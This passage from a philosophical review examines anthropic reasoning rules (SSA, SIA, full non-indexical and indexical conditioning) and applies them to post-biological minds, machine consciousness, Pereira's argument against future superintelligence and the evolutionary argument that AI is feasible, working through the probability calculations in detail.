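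If we are alone, the only behaviourally sophisticated species would also be the only conscious one, so there would be no coincidence for the Copernican principle to rule out. The point about abilities would still apply, since we can ask whether a species with another chemistry would be conscious even if none exists. But an appeal to luck could no longer support it.

### Machines built to imitate us

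Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception to their principle for some machines that behave like conscious beings, which they call consciousness mimics. In the standard example of mimicry, the viceroy butterfly looks like the toxic monarch because predators avoid butterflies that look like monarchs, so its pattern alone is not good evidence that it is toxic. Similarly, a toy that says "hello" does so because children understand the word as a greeting, not because the toy means to greet anyone.

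Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are mimics in this sense. In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust a model to match patterns in human-written text. Conscious people write about their feelings, so a successful model will too, whether or not it has any. The model's statements about feelings therefore have a Bayes factor close to 1. Later training can also reward correct answers and successful actions, which makes the models less purely mimics, but Schwitzgebel and Pober think mimicry still explains most of the models' humanlike behaviour.

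The exception removes one reason to think that these systems are conscious, but it does not show that they are not. A mimic can have the property it imitates, and some viceroys may be toxic to some predators. Imitation could also produce that property if the audience were demanding enough, since the easiest way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one.

Post-biological minds need not be mimics. Schwitzgebel and Pober expect that a robotic probe from another civilisation would be designed to explore, communicate and repair itself, not to fool or delight an audience. They would therefore presume that it was conscious if its behaviour was sophisticated enough, unless there was some other reason for doubt. On that presumption, most of Dick's long-lived machines would count as minds. The presumption might extend even to a lineage that began with language models, because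 the mimicry argument would no longer apply to machines that had learned mainly by acting in the world.

If most machines are unconscious mimics, however, humans would be special among behaviourally sophisticated entities, which is a problem for the Copernican principle. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that mimics are probably rare in the universe, but this is less plausible if machines outnumber biological species by a million to one and most of them began as imitations of their makers. Schwitzgebel and Pober can instead leave mimics out of the comparison, or remain undecided about whether mimics are conscious.

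The two philosophers also disagree about silicon chips. Pober thinks we should assume a substrate cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that the Copernican argument provides no such reason for present chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept consciousness in other substrates, excluding chips is arbitrary if they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. If a post-biological civilisation still ran on hardware like ours, a count of minds would exclude its members under Pober's rule but could include them under Schwitzgebel's.

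Machines that lasted a billion years would have to find energy, replace their own parts and perhaps rebuild themselves entirely, as living things do. That would probably distinguish them from present computers in a way that matters to Seth. He could still reasonably doubt that they were conscious, because replacing a worn part is far from the constant self-renewal of a cell. But these machines, the most likely to form a post-biological majority, would be harder to exclude on biological grounds than a chatbot is.

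## What our existence and our biological nature are evidence for

If post-biological minds outnumber biological ones by a million to one, we might wonder why we are biological. Whether our being biological is a good reason to doubt that post-biological minds are so numerous depends on how we should reason from facts about ourselves. Philosophers disagree about that even for the simplest such fact, that we exist.

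### Ten people or a thousand

*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) sets out the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) at length. Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Bostrom also named SIA, but he rejects it.

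In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) compares the rules using a thought experiment from Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room and cannot see the others. You find that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

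Under SSA you start at even odds, because there would be people in the rooms either way. Your chance of a number between 1 and 10 is 1 if the coin landed heads and 10/1,000 if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

Under SIA, you weight each outcome by the number of people it creates, so before you look at your room number, the odds of heads to tails are 10 to 1,000. Your low room number is 100 times as likely under heads, which brings the odds back to even.

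| Rule | Probability of heads before you see your number | After you see it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

The second row uses both rules, because you still treat yourself as a random draw when you look at the number. From here on, "SIA" means both rules together and "SSA" means SSA alone.

Olum defends SIA by imagining two experiments with a large pool of volunteers. In one, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks either ten or a thousand volunteers at random. Being picked is then evidence for the larger number, as SIA implies. In the other, the experimenter has already decided that you will take part either way, so being picked is no evidence about how many were picked, as SSA implies. Olum thinks God's coin toss is like the first experiment, because everyone in the rooms is in the same position, whereas an experimenter who guarantees your place treats you differently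 from most of the others. SSA also implies an odd jump in probability. Before you see your number, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 if heads would create one person, but zero if heads would create nobody.

SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. About 60 billion people have been born so far. If 200 billion people will ever live, a random person is 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 60 billion as if 200 trillion will. SSA therefore multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1,000. SIA cancels this exactly because it favours the larger total by the same factor.

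### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, use a thought experiment to illustrate a drawback of SIA. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. As they prepare to run an experiment that will decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely.

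In another version, the theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers occur. The physicists run an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, and the result favours the lower density. The philosopher loses a bet on the outcome but still thinks the odds are a million to one in favour of the higher density, and bets again. This version more closely matches the question of how common life is. If p is the chance that a given site produces observers, the expected number of observers is proportional to p, so under SIA the likelihood is also proportional to p.

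Olum accepts that the philosopher is right, and suggests that we should perhaps assign lower priors to theories that propose larger universes. A stranger who offers to return ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today is probably lying, and one who offers ten million is much more likely to be. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that lower priors for larger universes would not help in the second version, where both universes are the same size.

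Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, defends SIA's answer for the second version with a different thought experiment, in which intelligent beings made of plasma live in every star, whether or not it has planets. Those in the Sun look at Earth and find people. Their existence did not depend on Earth, so for them Earth is a site chosen without regard to whether it had life, and finding people there is ordinary evidence that p is high. We could exchange all our information with them. Neal thinks two parties with the same information should reach the same conclusion, and under SIA they do.

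Under SSA, people and star-beings agree only if they belong to one reference class, and the answer then depends on how many star-beings there are. If there are very few, life on Earth is almost no evidence about p. If they greatly outnumber everyone on planets, life on Earth is as strong evidence about p as it is under SIA. It is hard to see why the number of star-beings should affect our estimate of how often planets produce observers. Neal grants that this does not refute SSA, and a follower of Carter can add that there are no star-beings, so nobody whose existence doesn't depend on Earth has in fact examined it.

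Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument. They think SSA is correct only in special cases, and that the reference class may change with what a person knows at the time.

Burock (2025) makes a statistical objection to SIA in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*. Suppose a forest has either one pack of five wolves or one pack of ten, and that someone is going to show you a wolf in either case. Seeing the wolf is no evidence about the size of the pack. But if both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger one. Burock argues that we are in the first situation, because only one theory of the universe is true and we were going to observe ourselves under either, and that SIA wrongly applies the second calculation. Whether we were going to observe ourselves under either theory is disputed. Olum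 thinks we are more like someone walking through the forest with no guarantee of seeing a wolf, who would be more likely to meet one if the pack had ten.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal agrees with most of SIA's results but regards both rules as ad hoc. His alternative, Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC), is to use all your evidence, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. You treat this evidence as the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists, leaving out the fact that this someone is you, which philosophers call indexical information.

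The trivial details matter because they make you almost unique. Let ε be the tiny chance that a given observer would have all your memories. If there are M observers, the chance that at least one has them is about εM. FNC therefore favours larger populations in proportion to their size, as SIA does, but it needs no reference class. The approximation fails only if duplicates of you are likely, and Neal estimates that this would require the universe to be about 10 to the power of 30 billion times as large as its observable part.

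Brewer and colleagues think FNC leads to the same presumptuous conclusions as SIA. They develop Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), a variant that Neal had mentioned only briefly. Their imaginary reasoner, Alice, treats as evidence both that someone with her memories exists and that she is the one selected from among all observers. Nobody really selects her, so they suggest imagining a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories and cannot predict which of the M observers will run it.

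If M is at least 1, the chance that Alice exists is εM and the chance that she is the one selected is 1/M. The product is:

εM × 1/M = ε

The number of observers has cancelled out. If M is zero, the product is zero. The likelihood is therefore ε times the probability that there are any observers at all. Suppose there are N sites, that life arises at each with probability θ, and that observers follow with probability φ where it does. The chance of observers at a given site is then θφ, which gives:

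P(Alice exists and is selected) = ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)^N]

Without the selection step, the likelihood would be about Nθφε, which is the result under FNC. The product θφ is the p of the earlier formulas, so FIC gives Carter's nearly flat likelihood. FIC also has two features that critics dislike in SSA: it supports a universe with one observer exactly as much as one with a trillion, and it reproduces the doomsday argument.

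### The same prior with two likelihoods

To see how much this choice matters, suppose p is log-uniform between 10^-30 and 1 and there are 10^22 sites. The prior covers 30 factors of ten, three of them above 0.001.

| Likelihood | p below 10^-22 | p from 10^-22 to 0.001 | p above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior only) | 27% | 63% | 10% |
| p (SIA and FNC) | practically 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 − (1 − p)^N (SSA and FIC) | 1.5% | 85% | 13.5% |

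The 99.9% is the earlier result for counting one's own existence in full. The other likelihood is almost flat above 10^-22 and falls off below it, which removes most of the lowest eight factors of ten. About 22 remain, so the top three make up a little under 14% of what remains.

Neither result depends much on the prior's lower limit. If the limit were 10^-100, the prior probability that p exceeds 0.001 would be 3%, but the posteriors would still be 99.9% and 13.5%. The number of sites affects only the posterior under SSA and FIC. With 10^30 sites or more, observers would probably exist somewhere for nearly every value of p in the original range, and that posterior would return to about 10%.

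FNC's 99.9% leaves out something else we know, which is that we have not met anyone. Neal adds this in. Let K be the number of sites near enough for a species to have reached us or made itself known by now, and f the fraction of species that would have done so. The expected number of such species is fKp, and if they arise independently, the chance that there are none is exp(−fKp). The likelihood becomes:

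p × exp(−fKp)

This is highest when fKp = 1, so FNC favours more observers only up to the point where about one other species should have reached us. With the same prior, the probability that p exceeds 0.001 is then about exp(−0.001 × fK). If K is a billion, this probability is 37% when one species in a million would have reached us, and practically zero when every species would have. FNC is therefore less presumptuous than the bare thought experiment suggests, but its result depends on how far other species would spread, which is also unknown.

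### Life's early start again

Brewer and colleagues also apply FIC to the date of life's origin. They assume that life begins at a constant rate λ on each of N habitable planets, within a window of length T, and that every planet with life has the same number of observers, m. Alice lives at time t_now on a planet where life began at time t_a.

If K planets have life (K now standing for a different number), the chance that one of them has someone with Alice's dates and memories is proportional to:

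K × m × ε × λ exp(−λt_a) / [1 − exp(−λT)]

The chance that Alice is the one selected is 1/(mK). When we multiply the two, m and K cancel, as M did before. All that is left of K is the requirement that it be at least 1, which has probability 1 − exp(−NλT). Brewer and colleagues write the result as three factors:

[1 − exp(−NλT)] × [1 − exp(−λt_now)] / [1 − exp(−λT)] × λ exp(−λt_a) / [1 − exp(−λt_now)]

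The first factor is the chance that anyone exists. The next is the chance that life had begun by now, given that it begins within the window. The last is how likely life was to begin when it did, given that it had begun by now. In the table, life begins after 0.5 billion years, the present is 4.5 billion years after the start, and the window is 10 billion years long. The table uses only a million planets, as Brewer and colleagues do for illustration.

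| Origins per billion years (λ) | Someone exists | Life had begun by now | Date of origin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10^-7 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10^-9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

The evidence favours a rate of 2 over 0.001 by a factor of only about 7. Below 0.001, the product hardly changes until λ is so low that life is unlikely to exist anywhere, which with 10^22 planets would happen at around 10^-23. FNC would drop the selection step and keep only λ exp(−λt_a), so it would favour a rate of 2 over 0.001 by more than 700 to 1, and over 10^-7 by about 7 million to 1.

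Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that m may differ between living planets. If planets where life starts early have more observers, an early start is weaker evidence and the factor of 7 is too high.

### Does the reference class problem disappear?

SSA's critics have long complained that its answers change with the reference class. In one of Olum's examples, God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. Given that you are human, the probability of heads is 99% if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 50% if they don't. You would therefore have to decide how intelligent a chimpanzee must be to count, even though you already know you are human.

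FIC has a reference class too, because Alice has to be selected from something. Brewer and colleagues argue that this problem is only apparent, and disappears when we write the unknowns as proportions instead of population sizes. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and doesn't know how many people live in any country. If she treats herself as selected from the combined population of Wales and the United States, the likelihood that she was born in Wales is the Welsh share of that population. With a uniform prior for this share, the probability that Wales has more people than the United States rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

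If she instead takes herself to be selected from the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood is the Welsh share of a different total. But this share is a product, like the birthplaces in Sydney and Australia:

share who are Welsh = share who are from the UK × share of the UK who are Welsh

Alice's evidence supports high values of both factors. The likelihood is proportional to the Welsh share of the UK whether she was selected from the UK alone or from the larger class. Brewer and colleagues add the condition that her class must include everyone the question is about. If she wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh, it must include everyone in the UK. If it included only Alice, the denominator would disappear and FIC would become FNC.

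This removes only some of the dependence on the class. The two classes give the same answer only if the factors are independent in the prior. Suppose Alice has two hypotheses. On the first, 10% of the UK is Welsh and the UK is 50% of the larger class. On the second, 20% of the UK is Welsh but the UK is only 5% of the larger class. With the UK as her class, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by 2 to 1. With the larger class, the likelihoods are 0.05 and 0.01, so the evidence favours the first by 5 to 1. Both classes are large enough for a question about the UK. Brewer and colleagues give a formula that allows for such links between proportions, and say that links are normal in problems of this kind. Alice can avoid the conflict by always using the largest class, but then she has to know what that class includes.

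The condition about size sets no limit on what the class must include. In Olum's example, the coin determines what share of the humans and chimpanzees are human, so a large enough class must include the chimpanzees, and the probability of heads is 99%. If tails adds 990 rocks instead, the coin determines what share of the people and rocks are people, and the same reasoning again gives 99%. Hardly anyone would accept that being a person rather than a rock is evidence about a fair coin. Brewer and colleagues say that reference classes don't have to involve consciousness, and that we could reason from the features of one rock to rocks in general. We could leave rocks out of Alice's class because they have no memories to reason from, but that means deciding what Alice might have been, which is the original problem.

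### Why we are not machines

One hypothesis is that, over the whole of history, machine observers outnumber biological observers by a million to one. Another is that there are equally many of each. We know that we are biological.

If SSA applies and the reference class includes all observers, the chance of being biological is 1/1,000,001 if machines outnumber biological observers by a million to one, and 1/2 if the two are equally common. Being biological therefore favours an equal split by a Bayes factor of about 500,000. Someone who began at 1,000 to one in favour of the machine majority should end at about 500 to one against it.

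Under SIA, the answer depends on whether the two hypotheses have the same number of biological observers or the same total number of observers. Suppose both include 100 billion biological observers. There are about 10^17 observers in all if machines are in the majority, and 2 × 10^11 if the split is equal. SIA favours the larger population by 500,000 to one, and our being biological then favours the equal split by the same factor, so the odds do not change. FNC gives the same result in one step, because the chance that a biological person with your memories exists does not depend on how many machines there are. If the two hypotheses instead have the same total, so that more machines mean fewer people, SIA gives the same answer as SSA.

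| Rule | Reference class | What both hypotheses share | Bayes factor for an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA or FIC | All observers | Makes no difference | 500,000 |
| SIA or FNC | Not needed | Number of biological observers | 1 |
| SIA or FNC | Not needed | Total number of observers | 500,000 |
| SSA | Evolved beings only | Makes no difference | 1 |

The second row seems right for SIA here, because machines that come after their makers, or that live around other stars, add to the biological observers who have already lived rather than replacing them.

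The last row is correct because every evolved being is biological on either hypothesis. Brewer and colleagues would reject that class as too small for the question, and Neal's point about sharing information also counts against it. Suppose every person has one machine friend, and the two share everything they know. The person, using the class of evolved beings, learns nothing about the ratio. The machine, using the class of machines, notices that it has a human friend. Only one machine in a million would have one if machines were in the majority, so it concludes that an equal split is favoured by a million to one. The friends disagree although they have the same information. If both use the class of all observers, they arrive at a factor of 500,000, and if both use SIA with the number of people fixed, they arrive at 1. The narrow class therefore looks like the weakest way to avoid SSA's conclusion,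 and SIA looks like a better one.

Neal considers SSA's answer in such cases at least as presumptuous as anything SIA implies. Suppose that a trillion humans will ever live, and that Jupiter may have intelligent beings, in which case there will be 10^16 of them. SSA lowers the odds that they exist by a factor of 10,000 before anyone has looked. Similarly, because there are about 10^21 bacteria for every human on Earth, SSA lowers the odds that bacteria are intelligent by that factor, on the grounds that if they were, we would probably be bacteria. This seems the wrong reason to doubt that bacteria are intelligent.

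The relevant ratio is between numbers of individuals, not numbers of civilisations. Brewer and colleagues make this point about stars. We orbit a Sun-like star although red dwarfs are far more common, which is some evidence against red dwarfs having most of the universe's observers. But red dwarfs may have fewer observers because Sun-like stars produce larger populations, not because Sun-like stars produce more civilisations. Similarly, Dick's claim that nearly all civilisations are post-biological is compatible with our being biological, even under SSA, if each post-biological civilisation is a single mind or a handful of minds.

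### An argument against superintelligence

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses this kind of reasoning to predict the future of AI. The argument concerns AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, and it has three premises:

- If we create one such AI, there will be many.
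- If there are many, most of the conscious experience that ever exists will be theirs.
- Most conscious experience probably does not belong to such AIs, because ours should be fairly typical.

Pereira concludes that we will probably never create a superintelligent AI. The argument does not identify any obstacle to creating one, and Pereira claims only that it should lower our confidence that we will. It also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be at least 10 miles long.

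The third premise needs more than SSA. Animals vastly outnumber people, so if a mouse counts as an observer, we are already far from typical. Pereira proposes weighting each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. A human mind would then count for much more than a mouse's, just as water is more typical of Earth's surface than land even though there are more countries than oceans. A superintelligence with an enormous mind would also count heavily, so the argument would still apply if there were only a few of them. Pereira also infers that human-level intelligence must be fairly common on planets with animals, since otherwise most experience would belong to animals.

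The weighting makes the argument harder to accept. Nobody has measured the size of a mind in this sense, and Pereira concedes that human minds may not be large enough to make up for the number of animals. The main reason for the weighting is that it would make us typical, which is the point in dispute. Someone could equally take the number of animals to show that observers like us can be very unusual, which would make it less puzzling that we are not superintelligent machines.

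Pereira considers whether future computers might run simulated people instead of superintelligences, which would make minds like ours common again. Pereira replies that a simulation can never do more computing than the machine that runs it, so simulated people are unlikely to have enough experience in total to have that effect.

### Unconscious machines and early observers

Another possibility, which biological views of consciousness leave open, is that the machines are not observers. Pereira replies that brains understand things even though single neurons don't, so a computer could too, even if its parts don't. But the online post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* starts from the same anthropic premises and concludes that the machines will not be conscious, although its author puts little weight on this conclusion and suspects that the whole method is unreliable.

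Suppose three hypotheses have equal prior probability: conscious machines and people are equally numerous, conscious machines outnumber people by a million to one, or unconscious machines outnumber people by the same ratio. Under SSA, the likelihoods of being a biological observer are 1/2, about one in a million, and 1, so the posteriors are 1/3, practically zero, and 2/3. The probability that machines vastly outnumber people is still 2/3. Being biological has practically ruled out only a vast majority of conscious machines, so whether it counts against building superintelligence depends on how likely we thought it was that such machines would be conscious.

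Counting machine observers is also harder than counting people. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, point out that some computers carry out every calculation twice for reliability. If one of them ran a conscious simulation, it is unclear whether there would be one observer or two. They find no principled place to stop counting, and ask whether a magnetic tape that stores a simulated person's brain states would count too. A footnote adds that brains are even more redundant than computers. If redundancy counts, each of us might be a great many observers, and we could still be typical even if far more machines followed us on very efficient hardware. They call the idea unattractive, but if each brain counted as a million observers and each machine as one, machines that outnumbered brains a million to one would make up only half of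 all observers.

Another reply is that some observers have to come early, and evolved minds come before machine minds. Every history with a machine majority therefore also has biological observers who could wonder why they are not machines. According to the post about AGI, prehistoric people could have used the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that modern civilisation was unlikely.

Pereira's defence uses an example from Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, even though the three early people certainly exist and will lose that bet. This shows that the small number of early observers can matter even when they are certain to exist. But we already know that we are in the position of the early three, and we are asking whether the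 5,000 will ever exist. The example does not help with that question, because SSA and SIA agree about which century to bet on but disagree about what being early shows.

A commenter on the post compares two universes. Each has 10^11 humans, but in one, 10^50 conscious machines follow. Under SSA, a human should be almost certain of living in the universe without machines. But if both universes exist, half of all humans who reason this way are mistaken, and SIA's even odds are correct. Defenders of SSA can accept this, because they too count everyone in both universes when both are real. They conclude that a human is almost certainly in the universe without machines only when one universe exists and we don't know which.

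For the same reason, we can learn little about our own future from the argument if there are many civilisations and we know how they usually turn out. Suppose that half of all technological species have a million machine observers for each biological one, and the other half have no machine observers. Biological observers are then divided equally between the two kinds of species, so being biological is no evidence about which kind ours is. Neal makes the corresponding point about the doomsday argument, which has force only when we don't know how long intelligent species last. Pereira's conclusion is likewise about how often species throughout the universe produce superintelligence, so a particular species could still produce it even if most others did not.

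## How knowledge of what is physically possible should enter

Every rule for reasoning from our own existence needs a prior, and researchers have chosen most priors for mathematical convenience. A better prior would use what physicists, chemists and engineers know about how life and minds can arise. But much of that knowledge is about what is possible, and people easily mistake it for knowledge of what is common.

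### Four claims

"Life can arise from non-living matter" could mean that no known law forbids it, that a known process can produce life, that the process is likely to succeed at a given site, or that it happens often. The table gives an everyday example of each claim.

| Claim | Example | What it permits in a prior |
|---|---|---|
| No known law forbids it | All the air in a room gathers in one half | A probability above zero, with no lower limit on the rate |
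| A known process can produce it | Shuffling puts a pack of cards in perfect order | A rate calculated from the process, however low |
| It is likely at a given site | A pond freezes during an Arctic winter | Most of the probability on rates near 1 |
| It happens often | Somebody wins a national lottery | An expected number well above 1 |

If each air molecule is equally likely to be in either half of a room, the chance that n molecules are all in the left half is 1/2ⁿ. That is about one in 1,000 for ten molecules and one in 10^30 for a hundred. A room contains more than 10^26 molecules, so nobody should expect to see this happen, although no physical law rules it out. We understand card shuffling well enough to calculate that a random shuffle puts a 52-card deck in one particular order about once in 10^68 attempts. An event that is very unlikely at any given site can still happen often if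 there are enough sites, just as people often win lotteries because millions of tickets are sold, even though each ticket has almost no chance.

Life on Earth shows that life is physically possible and that some process produces it, but nobody knows the process well enough to calculate a rate. We know more about how intelligence arises, because natural selection can produce it once there are animals with nerve cells, but we still can't calculate how often it does. Engineers know how to build AI because they already do it, but they can't infer from this how many other species would build it.

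If the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, similar planets should have similar chances of producing life. Those chances could all be one in two or all be one in 10^50, so uniform laws don't imply that life is common, although people sometimes argue that they do.

### The principle of plenitude

The principle of plenitude, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy traced back to Plato, holds that the universe contains every possible form of existence. Aristotle disagreed, writing that what is possible need not be actual. The Roman poet Lucretius applied the principle to astronomy. He thought that if an event in the sky had several possible explanations, each was true in some world, though perhaps not in ours.

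In a finite universe, a physically possible event may be too unlikely to happen anywhere. The expected number of cases is the number of sites, N, times the chance per site, p, so we should expect the event somewhere only if p is above about 1/N.

When p is unknown, the chance that the event happens somewhere among N sites is roughly the share of the prior that lies above 1/N. If p is log-uniform between 10^-100 and 1, that share is 22% for 10^22 sites and only 25% for a thousand times as many. A very large universe is therefore a weaker reason to expect life or intelligence elsewhere than it seems, unless we can rule out most of the very low values of p.

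In an infinite universe with infinitely many independent sites, anything with the same non-zero chance at each site will happen infinitely often. Having infinitely many sites doesn't guarantee this on its own, because the sites might not vary in the right way, just as the even numbers go on forever without including an odd one. An infinite universe also doesn't raise the fraction of sites where something happens. If one site in 10^100 has life and each region the size of our observable universe has 10^22 sites, only one region in 10^78 has life. The nearest other life would typically be about 10^26 times as far away as the edge of the observable universe.

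### The brain as proof of possibility

One case is enough to prove that something is possible, and human brains prove that matter can be intelligent. Nobody needs a random sample for this, just as nobody needs one to show that grey crows exist. Going from brains to machines takes a further argument, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets one out:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
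3. If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, which seems true of every organ in the body. The second premise assumes that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. The physicist Roger Penrose disputes this for the brain, arguing that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes. A mind that depended on something non-physical might be impossible to build, but Chalmers sees little evidence that brains work that way.

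The third premise is true almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This measure leaves open whether the emulation would be conscious. It also makes slight differences between silicon neurons and real ones less of a problem, since an emulation only has to behave approximately like a brain.

The argument is about possibility and does not tell us how hard the engineering would be. For that, Chalmers and others turned to evolution.

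### The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes, and Moravec thought animal intelligence should give engineers the same confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers adds that evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. In 2010 he thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised if it came within three decades.

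Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell out the premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs evidence about engineers that evolution cannot provide. Someone confident that engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution would not need the evolutionary argument.

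The selection effect applies to the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses. On the first, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. On the second, which they call Hard Intelligence, such algorithms are rare and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Under either hypothesis, every evolved civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

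Moravec's comparison is stronger for flight than for intelligence. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, and our existence did not require any of them to fly. As far as we know, human-level intelligence has evolved only once, in our own lineage, where we were bound to find it.

Chalmers allowed that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck". He tried to strengthen the argument by specifying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and non-miraculously", and he counted extraordinary luck as a way of denying this. But this wording does not remove the problem, because on Hard Intelligence nothing miraculous happens on the successful planets. There are enough planets for a very unlikely process to succeed on a few of them.

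### Verdicts under SSA and SIA

Shulman and Bostrom show that the two main rules of anthropic reasoning treat the second premise very differently. Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis. We can still learn from traits that our existence did not require. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then favours the higher figure by a factor of 100.

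This verdict holds only if the universe is large enough to contain observers under both hypotheses. With 10^22 living planets and a success rate of one in 10^1000, the chance that anyone existed would be only 10^-978, and our existence would refute Hard Intelligence even under SSA. The hypothesis remains viable only if there are something like 10^1000 living planets or the rate is less extreme.

Under SIA, our existence favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10^1000. Like the presumptuous philosopher, a follower of SIA should still bet against Hard Intelligence even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such confidence may seem objectionable.

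However, SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers see what we see, an old planet and no other civilisations, so it does not favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear as late as ours did. SIA therefore seems to favour a middle level of difficulty, where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but usually takes several billion years.

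Shulman and Bostrom argue that if computers could run conscious simulations of people, beings with our observations might be far more numerous inside simulations than outside them. SIA would then strongly favour our being simulated. This would also support the view that AI is feasible, since advanced AI would make large simulated populations easier to produce. But it would undermine the assumption that the old, empty galaxy we see is real.

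Followers of SSA have to look at the details of evolution instead. Abilities that evolved independently in octopuses and crows are evidence against some ways intelligence could be hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom also use the hard-steps model to infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. This limits the number of recent hard steps but not their difficulty, and a single step could be hard enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare. They conclude that SSA gives the second premise perhaps moderate support.

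Intelligence might not be hard to engineer, even if it was hard to evolve. A computer runs on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. If the hard steps were the origins of life and of cells with a nucleus, human-level intelligence could be very rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to build for the one species that had it.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

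Another version of the argument assumes that engineers could repeat evolution's search on computers. They would run genetic algorithms, which vary candidate solutions and keep the best ones, until intelligence evolved again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take if the simulation had to match the work done by animals' nervous systems.

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10^19 |
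| Neurons per insect, using the fruit fly | 10^5 |
| Total neurons, with other animals included | 10^25 |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | From about 1 to 10^10, depending on detail |
| Speed-up needed to fit a billion years into one | 10^9 |

Multiplying the last three rows gives between 10^34 and 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year. Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44, so their lower figure is about 1,000 times smaller than these inputs imply. The fastest computer at the time performed 10^16 operations per second. If that figure had grown tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate at which ordinary computers were improving, it would have reached almost 10^31 after another century.

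They thought engineers could need far less computation than evolution's whole history would take to simulate, because evolution also selected for traits other than intelligence, such as disease resistance, and kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. But they could not say whether the reduction would be by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The selection effect could also increase the computation needed. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a reliable search would have to simulate about a million planets.

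This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because developers built today's leading AI models by another route, machine learning, in which a system improves by learning from its environment. Chalmers had listed it as one of four routes, along with emulating a brain, artificial evolution, and writing the program directly.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Over a year, the lower of the 2012 figures, 10^31 operations per second, comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations, some 3 trillion times 10^26.

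The 10^26 operations leave out the evolution and human thought that produced the text the models learn from, so the gap does not measure how much better engineers are than evolution at finding intelligence. The comparison does show that nobody had to rerun evolution, so the amount of computation needed to rerun it was a poor guide to when capable AI would arrive.

### What AI adds as of late 2026

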